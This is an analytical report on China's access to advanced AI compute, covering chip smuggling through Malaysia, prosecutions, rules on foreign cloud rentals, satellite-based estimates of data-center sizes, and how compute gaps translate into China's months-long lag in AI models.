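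The method works only if smugglers deceive one customs office but not the other, which they have a reason to do. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced American AI chips since 2025, so an honest declaration there would stop the shipment. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at the country's main airport seized 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, that had been declared as electric components. According to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), officials linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. Such a shipment adds to the mismatch if it gets through and the buyer declares it as servers in China.

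Legal trade can also produce a gap between import and export figures. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a trader in Singapore who sells them on to China, the Chinese data will show an import from Malaysia and the Malaysian data an export to Singapore. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's new plant in Johor could ship up to 5,000 racks a month, and that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled racks there since 2023. Many of those servers may contain no restricted chips. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may also be missing from export statistics. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values do not, but these add too little to explain a sixfold difference.

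Even if all $3.2 billion of the missing trade was smuggling, it would account for only part of Epoch AI's total. The Supermicro case implies a price of about $17,700 per H100e. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy 180,000 H100e, or 27% of the median estimate. If the Chinese declarations reflect black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, the same sum would buy 90,000 to 120,000. The rest of Epoch AI's total would have had to come through other countries or under false labels at both export and import.

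Searching trade records for chips by name finds far less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit with mostly US government funding, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian mismatch. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, shortly before Washington tightened its controls (see Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. It says these counts almost certainly understate the flow. The search misses any shipment whose records don't name the chip. Some of the shipments it found may be legitimate, since companies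 send chips to countries such as Vietnam for testing.

### Prosecutions

The Supermicro case is the largest so far. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, in a scheme that began around October 2023. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which relays Reuters. His plea makes it much harder to dispute that a scheme existed, but it does not establish that the other two are guilty.

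A front company bought $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment states outright only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that at least $1.25 billion did, because the indictment also says that the front company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China.

Other cases are smaller. Federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). At the Supermicro price, that would be about 17,000 H100e. A plea deal in a case against the company Hao Global covers 1,776 GPUs believed to have reached China. Singapore police arrested three men in February 2025 over servers that went on to Malaysia, according to Pacific Forum. The US government says it has charged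 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration.

Epoch AI's middle assumption is that three smuggled chips go undetected for every one detected. An arrest over shipments from 2024 or 2025 may therefore only move chips from the undetected group to the detected one. New cases raise the estimate of total smuggling only if they keep appearing faster than that assumption allows.

Megaspeed matters more because it accounts for so much of Epoch AI's list and has not been in court. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Justice Department has since taken over a criminal investigation, but the statement confirming this announced no charges against the company or its chief executive, Alice Huang (Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*).

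In November 2026 a rack with 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data center that financing documents connect to Huang. Its maker, Gigabyte of Taiwan, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte says it had the export permits and a signed promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations. The rack amounts to only about 180 H100e, but it took roughly a year to surface. Epoch AI published its study in April, before this case was public, so some of the 2025 smuggling that counted as undetected then had not yet been made public.

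Some diversion may start with chips obtained inside the United States. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold some of them to firms in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)). A count by location would include these chips in the US total until they left the country, and leased chips could remain Chinese-owned while customers in a third country used them.

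### Computing power rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could usually rent one, because American rules covered the sale and shipment of chips but not their remote use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes renting capacity in Southeast Asia as an established way for Chinese companies to get access to chips.

The biggest Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Alibaba's cloud division also runs its own sites in the region and opened its third Malaysian data center in July 2025. Alibaba still needed a license to buy restricted chips for those sites, because the requirement depends on where a company's parent is headquartered.

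Smaller Chinese companies have also used computing power abroad. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built AI models on rented Nvidia servers and planned to take the models home. Their company had earlier signed the rental contract through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore increased its scrutiny of AI exports, the Malaysian data center asked the company to use an entity registered in Malaysia instead (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*). Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that it was verifying the report.

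There is much less evidence on how much computing power China rents abroad than on smuggling. The best available estimate is ChinaTalk's, of about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. A fifth of its April total of 2.8 million H100e would be 560,000, not far from Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips. Megaspeed's size shows that such a figure is at least possible. If the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites were the same mix as the missing ones, they came to about 190,000 H100e. If Chinese customers used all of them, Megaspeed alone would have supplied a third of the total.

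Rented compute is probably more useful for training a leading model than the same amount of smuggled compute. A cloud company can offer thousands of new chips in one working cluster, whereas one dealer told The New York Times that his customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. But rented compute is easier to take away, because Washington can cut off the cloud company's supply of chips.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a remote-access bill to close this route, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Without that legislation, the Commerce Department issued its own remote-access rule in November, with the limit of 12 million TPP (roughly 750 H100s).

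The limit applies to all of a site's Chinese customers combined. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work between sites, because data centers that share workloads count as one. Chinese companies would need about 750 unconnected data centers to keep 560,000 H100e under the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator also needs permission to turn chips already installed abroad over to Chinese customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that most chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need a license too, so companies could not easily avoid the restrictions by moving to the Gulf.

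The outcome for existing rentals is less clear. Data centers that were already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that wants to expand, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. The rule also makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "significant but contestable". The public can comment until January 19, and the defense act now before Congress may settle the question of authority.

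The supply of new AI chips to Southeast Asia has apparently slowed already. The Rakyat Post reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Chinese companies can still use the chips installed there, but if the pause lasts, those chips will age while American clusters grow.

### China's share with both added

At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100e. The five largest American owners held 14.2 million of these, and Chinese companies held about 1 million. Smuggling moves chips from other owners to China but doesn't increase the world total, because Epoch AI counted the chips when Nvidia sold them. The table's figures for rented chips are based on the assumption that ChinaTalk's one-fifth share also held at the end of 2025.

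| What counts as Chinese | H100e | Share of world total | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made in China | 1.0 million | 5% | 14 |
| With smuggled chips, low estimate | 1.3 million | 6% | 11 |
| With smuggled chips, median | 1.7 million | 8% | 9 |
| With smuggled chips, high estimate | 2.6 million | 13% | 5 |
| With rented chips and low smuggling | 1.6 million | 8% | 9 |
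| With rented chips and median smuggling | 2.1 million | 10% | 7 |
| With rented chips and high smuggling | 3.3 million | 16% | 4 |

The starting ratio is 14 to 1 because it uses rounded numbers; Epoch AI's own figures give 13 to 1. Including smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad brings the middle estimate of China's share of the world's compute to about 10% and reduces the American lead to about 7 to 1, with a range of roughly 4 to 9. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million would give a lead of 5 to 1, partly because it describes April 2026, when China had more chips.

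Uncertainty about smuggling affects the ratio more than any plausible change in the rental share. If Chinese companies rented a third of their compute instead of a fifth, the middle ratio would drop only from 7 to 6. Some chips counted as smuggled may also turn out to be rented, which wouldn't change the wider total because it includes both. Megaspeed's missing chips, for example, would count as rented if they are in an unlisted Malaysian data center that serves Chinese customers.

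Smuggling also has to keep growing to matter as much. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold in 2026, smugglers would have needed to bring in about a million H100e that year, twice their estimated total for 2025, to keep their share at 3%. They may not have managed that, since the Supermicro scheme was broken up and Megaspeed was cut off.

Hidden compute is also very unlikely to bring China close to parity. Chinese companies would have needed about 6 million smuggled or rented H100e to narrow the gap to 2 to 1 at the end of 2025. That is almost four times the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling.

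## The largest data centers and the best-supplied companies

A country with few chips can still put most of them in one place. Barath Harithas argues in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the main question is therefore whether China can give one laboratory enough compute to match the best American one, and that national totals do not show this. He compares the situation to nuclear deterrence, where a state can deter a rival that has many more warheads.

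Harithas thought China already had enough chips to match the roughly 100,000 GPUs that xAI was using in Memphis, then among the largest American training clusters. He expected that China could keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips, and perhaps to a million. But he thought a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips would no longer be enough if training one leading model takes millions of GPUs by 2030.

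His supply figures for the end of 2025 are 790,000 A800s and H800s (older Nvidia models made for China), 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 1.9 million of them equal about 285,000 H100e. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s.

### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Owners seldom publish how many chips a site holds, so Epoch AI estimates the number from outside. According to its *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. They compare images from different months to see when builders clear the land, finish the roof and install the cooling.

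Cooling is a good guide to size because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The analysts count and measure the fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the servers and network. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the electricity each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. When the owner has not named the chips, Epoch AI assumes they are the types that company was buying about three months earlier.

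Estimates of the computing capacity of the first phase of SpaceX's Colossus 2 draw on an image and a company filing. The image, from September 2025, showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts (MW). The later filing listed about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW for the servers. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power. At 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e) per chip, the site had about 278,000 H100e.

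Few sites can be checked this thoroughly. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure, though Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. The model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin until the analysts realized they had misidentified the cooling equipment. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI has not explained in detail how it reads the images, which makes its work harder for others to repeat.

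### Horinger, Ulanqab and Colossus 2

Huawei's Horinger campus is one of the best-documented Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Two more followed, in May and August 2026.

Epoch AI relied partly on colored blurs over the cooling fans in satellite images when it judged that the buildings were running. The cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so only a spinning fan leaves a colored blur. In March 2026, vapor was visible above the first building's cooling towers but not above the next building, where a crane was still working.

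Epoch AI cannot tell from spinning fans how many racks are full, so it assumes that about 76% are, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects another building to bring the total to 104,000 in late December 2026, and a fifth to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028, with 351 MW of IT power. The 2028 increase assumes 100,000 Ascend 950DTs at the same occupancy.

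Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, based on the American site's August total of 1.11 million H100e (Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026)). By late November, Epoch AI had raised that total to 1.475 million, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with 1.5 times Horinger's compute. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) covers a site near Beijing that runs on H20s, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) covers the Memphis cluster that Harithas used for comparison.

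| Site | Chips | H100e | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 276,000 | 340 | 810 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 123,000 | 221 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei 910B, 910C | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 | 190 |

Harithas's chip count is misleading because chips differ in computing power. Zhangbei's 32,000 H100e correspond to about 210,000 H20s. That is twice his 100,000-chip mark, but only a third of the computing power of 100,000 H100s. Zhangbei is much better suited to inference, because the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100.

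Harithas was right that China could build a cluster as powerful as 100,000 H100s, but the Ulanqab site seems to have reached that size about two years after xAI passed it in September 2024. Horinger now has almost exactly the capacity that the world's largest site, a Google data center with 80,000 H100e, had in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then. If that continued until early 2028, the largest site would have about 6.5 million H100e, and Horinger's projected 141,000 would be 2% of that. Epoch AI expects the Ulanqab site to be larger than Horinger, reaching 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027.

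A site with far less computing power than the largest can still train a strong model if its owner is willing to wait. Training xAI's Grok 4 took 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The Ulanqab chips, which lack FP8, would need about 200 uninterrupted days to do that much work if they ran at 30% of their FP16 peak. Colossus 2 could do it in about nine days, using FP8 at the same utilization. In practice, no single developer has all of Colossus 2 for one run, because SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

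Huawei has announced much larger systems. TechRadar's *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD* reports plans for a cluster of more than 520,000 Ascend 950s, which Huawei said would surpass xAI's Colossus. Each chip equals about half an H100e, so the cluster would have 263,000 H100e, slightly less than Colossus 1 has now. It would also use about half of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

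### Whether China could hide a larger site

Harithas expects China to hide its biggest clusters, for example by building them inside aluminum smelters or industrial parks near the Three Gorges Dam, where their electricity use would not stand out. He thinks the United States might not discover a major Chinese advance until one or two years later.

There could be undiscovered sites, because Epoch AI's database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79%, and most of its sites are in the United States. The three Chinese sites in the table have 236,000 H100e between them, a small part of what Chinese companies own. Tom's Hardware has reported plans for a data center in Xinjiang with 80,500 restricted Nvidia Hopper chips. If all the chips arrived, the site would be about as large as Horinger.

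Chip supply limits how large a hidden site could be. To match Colossus 2, China would need about 1.9 million 910Cs, which is more Ascend chips than Huawei will probably make in 2026. At Ulanqab's efficiency, they would draw 2.6 GW. A smelter could disguise the power lines, but the large amount of cooling equipment would be harder to hide.

A hidden site with 400,000 H100e is more plausible. It would use about 15% of the chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, plus Huawei's expected output for 2026. It would have 27% of Colossus 2's capacity, compared with 8% for Ulanqab, and could repeat the Grok 4 run in about two months. If such a site were discovered, much of Harithas's claim about training would therefore hold after all, though the United States would still have the largest site by a wide margin.

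China could also build a large cluster openly. The think tank CFR warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 could let it build some of the world's largest AI data centers. Sales have been far smaller, but the roughly 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong could fill a site almost five times as large as Ulanqab if Beijing let them all into the mainland and allocated them to one company.

### Compute by company

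Some leading developers rent their chips, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
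| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI alone used about as much compute as all Chinese companies owned, even with smuggled chips included.

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and Epoch AI converted this capacity into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales in those years. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100e.

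The other totals involve more guesswork, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's depends on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess what share of the company's compute goes to its AI laboratory rather than to advertising, recommendations or, in Google's case, cloud customers. It settled on about half for each, but the true shares could be a third or two-thirds, or higher still at Meta.

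OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, which left close to 900,000 H100e for research and training. Research had a larger share in 2024, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training and research at DeepMind took about 40% of Google's compute. No comparable split is available for Meta.

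No estimate of this quality has been published for any Chinese developer, and the best figures mostly cover single sites. ByteDance may have the 123,000 H100e at Ulanqab, and Alibaba has the 32,000 at Zhangbei. Alibaba and China Telecom also opened a data center with 10,000 of Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips, for both training and inference (Joshi, 2026, *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*). Both ByteDance and Alibaba own chips elsewhere and have rented more abroad, so their totals must be higher. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, lacks even a single-site figure.

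DeepSeek's figure comes from a leaked transcript of a private meeting in July 2026, at which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round and that the leak frustrated Liang. This suggests that the transcript reflects a real meeting, but does not confirm each number in it. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports Liang as saying that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The allocation amounts to between 8,000 and 13,000 H100e, depending on the chip model. DeepSeek also has an unknown number of Nvidia chips.

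DeepSeek's plans are larger. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 81,000 H100e, for a new data center in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, though DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

Money is another constraint on Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

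### Training on domestic chips

If Chinese laboratories could train their best models on Huawei chips, the concentration of compute would depend much less on smuggling, foreign rentals and American licenses. Huawei says its chips support DeepSeek's V4 model, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek used them for some of the training. Neither statement shows whether the chips were used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. In the later stages, the model largely writes answers that are then scored, so the demands on chips are much the same as in inference.

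Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's inference and much of this later training. He estimates that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of the work went to the smaller version of V4. Demand, excluding the free chatbot, is an estimated 3 to 10 trillion. Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is reasonable for this work. For pre-training, Cunningham puts the ratio at eight or ten to one, so the same 16,000 chips would match only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's GB300s.

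The delivery company Meituan makes a bolder claim. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The parameter count makes the job sound larger than it was, because LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. With Meituan's 35 trillion tokens, that gives:

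6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Grok 4 took about 64 times as many.

Meituan did not name the chips, but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950, so they were probably the older 910B or something similar. If so, 50,000 of them equal only 14,000 to 20,000 H100 equivalents. Cunningham calculates that they could have finished the training run in about 33 days at 30% utilization, a rate Huawei has reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

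The claim is therefore technically believable, but outsiders cannot verify it. Meituan says no failure forced it to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but it has not published how long the training run lasted, how fully it used the chips or how many breakdowns occurred. If the claim is true, the run would be a large advance on mid-2025, when Huawei had disclosed training runs on only several thousand of its chips. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

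Moonshot's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators consider a leading model, is a better test of whether domestic chips could produce one. Cunningham estimates that its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, using LongCat's token count because Moonshot has not disclosed K3's. He calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do this in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s would theoretically need five days. If K3 was trained on twice as many tokens, all these times would double. Cunningham also notes that Moonshot and DeepSeek still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

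### What concentration can and cannot offset

Harithas's argument is strongest for a single training run. China has enough chips for one as large as Grok 4's, and if K3 really needed so little compute, several Chinese companies could train models of its size without help from the state. How far the argument holds for the next American models depends on whether Chinese developers can keep matching them with much smaller runs.

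Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model, because developers first test designs and data on smaller versions. To give one laboratory as much compute for research and training as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, Beijing would have needed about 900,000 H100e. That was over 40% of the 2.1 million H100e available to Chinese companies at the time, by the middle estimate that includes smuggled and rented chips. The other Chinese laboratories would have had to share the rest with all other uses of AI, including chatbots, recommendation systems and factories.

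The chosen laboratory also could not use those 900,000 H100e as one machine, because they would be a mixture of H20s, Ascends, smuggled Blackwells and rented servers abroad. Chips from different makers use different software and network connections, and Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone in China has trained a single model across several brands. Experiments are smaller and can run separately, so the mixture would be less of a problem for them, and the laboratory could keep its most uniform cluster for the final training run.

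Concentrating computing power in one company would also reduce competition within China. The five American developers in Epoch AI's table used about 6.1 million H100e, nearly three times China's total, and each could try its own approach. To give one company a supply comparable to an American developer's, Beijing would have to choose among DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance and others before knowing whose ideas would work. Laboratories also borrow from each other, as Z.ai did from DeepSeek, so weakening the others could slow the chosen one.

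DeepSeek's plans show how strongly serving users competes with training for chips. TechNode reports that the company intends to use its 160,000 Ascend chips, its largest known order, for inference and currently has no plans to train on them. If even a research-focused laboratory needs that many chips to answer users, saving chips for one large training run would leave much of that demand unmet.

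## What the lag between models says about the gap

On most tests, Chinese models are only about half a year behind American ones. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had about seven times as much compute as Chinese companies could use, by the middle estimate that includes smuggled and rented chips. If training compute largely determines how good a model is, a gap that large should have left Chinese models further behind. Either compute matters less than the scaling evidence suggests, or Chinese companies have found ways to make up for the shortage, which may include copying American models.

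### From a compute ratio to a number of months

Comparing the two gaps means converting a ratio into time. The calculation uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer whose algorithms need a third of the arithmetic for the same result has three times as much effective compute on the same chips. If effective compute grows at the same steady rate in both countries, and the ratio between their training runs stays constant, then:

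lag in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose American developers train with 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers, and each year training compute grows 5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so the follower needs ln 16 ÷ ln 15 = 2.77 ÷ 2.71 = 1.02 years to make up the 16-fold difference, a lag of about 12 months.

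The result changes slowly with the ratio. Doubling the ratio from 16 to 32 adds only three months. Faster growth shortens the lag, because the follower takes less time to multiply its effective compute by a given factor.

| Yearly growth | Lag at 5 to 1 | Lag at 7 to 1 | Lag at 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute 2.5×, algorithms 3× | 10 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Training compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months |
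| Training compute 5×, algorithms 16× | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Training compute 5×, algorithms 60× | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |

The first row shows the result if training runs grow only as fast as global sales of AI chips. The last two use much higher estimates of algorithmic efficiency, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls once some model has already reached that level. The weighted average across many levels is a 60-fold improvement a year, and the median is 16-fold. Its forecast for the coming year is about 20-fold.

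Other researchers doubt that the rate is so high. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on the forum LessWrong called it an overestimate, but thought the usual figure of 3 was too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, found rates higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions can change an estimate almost tenfold. It also suggests that much of the improvement comes from better training data, and that some new methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a developer with fewer chips gains less from those methods, and the true lag would be longer than the formula gives.

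### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI has the longest series of measurements. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, so models that took different tests can be compared. According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145, a difference larger than the uncertainty in either score.

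Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. The closed models led by 8 points on average, about as much as GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, according to its *Our latest work*, so older scores may not match newer ones exactly.

Most other results from 2026 are close to Epoch AI's average. AISI puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, and CAISI's rating of GLM-5.2 implies a lag of six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint US and UK government assessment placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber skills. Moonshot claims that K3 is comparable to the best American models. DeepSeek, by contrast, says its V4-Pro falls short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase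 in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*).

A few reports give a much smaller lag. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026), a Beninese news site's summary of South China Morning Post reporting, says the lag shrank to a few weeks in July 2026, after Moonshot released K3 and Alibaba released Qwen3.8. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that researchers put it at three to six months.

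| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| AISI | Open-weight models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| US and UK governments | Kimi K3 on cyber tasks | About 6 months |
| Hindustan Times | Researchers' estimates | 3 to 6 months |
| La Nouvelle Tribune | After K3 and Qwen3.8 | A few weeks |

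All these figures measure how long ago an American model reached the level of China's best model today. Nobody can yet know how long China will take to match today's best American model. If the lag is growing, China will take longer than the lags in the table.

### Why public scores and release dates can mislead

The claim that China has caught up often rests on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which said the performance gap had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* gives the figure behind it, a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's top model over the best Chinese one in March 2026.

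That percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) lists ratings of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. A percentage of a rating means very little because the zero point is arbitrary, as it is in chess ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing the models. If Arena's ratings work like standard chess ratings, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Many voters ask everyday questions that both models answer well, and style probably influences some votes.

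On benchmarks with right and wrong answers, two models that score 96% and 98% look nearly equal, though the first makes twice as many mistakes and may be much worse at harder work. Developers can also train a model on problems similar to those in a public benchmark, but they have a harder time preparing for private government tests.

Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, the first Chinese model to do so (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*), while the two governments placed it half a year behind. Coding and hacking are different skills, so the contrast does not prove that Moonshot trained K3 for the leaderboard. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, even as people kept describing China as catching up or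 winning.

Unreleased models distort the comparison further. Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the lag, though this is its author's personal estimate. On the other hand, Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary. If so, tests of open-weight models will increasingly miss China's best work and make the lag look longer than it is.

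### The Institute for Progress estimate

The think tank IFP has made the best-known attempt to explain why the lag is so short. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimated that the top American laboratories had about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It then used the past relationship between compute and scores on Epoch AI's index to calculate that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead was about 6.5 months, half the expected length.

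IFP attributes the missing half to distillation. It estimated distillation's effect separately, from experiments such as those DeepSeek ran with its R1 model, and again got about 6.5 months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast script from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison follows from the formula, in which halving the lag has the same effect as taking the square root of the ratio, reducing it from 16 to 4.

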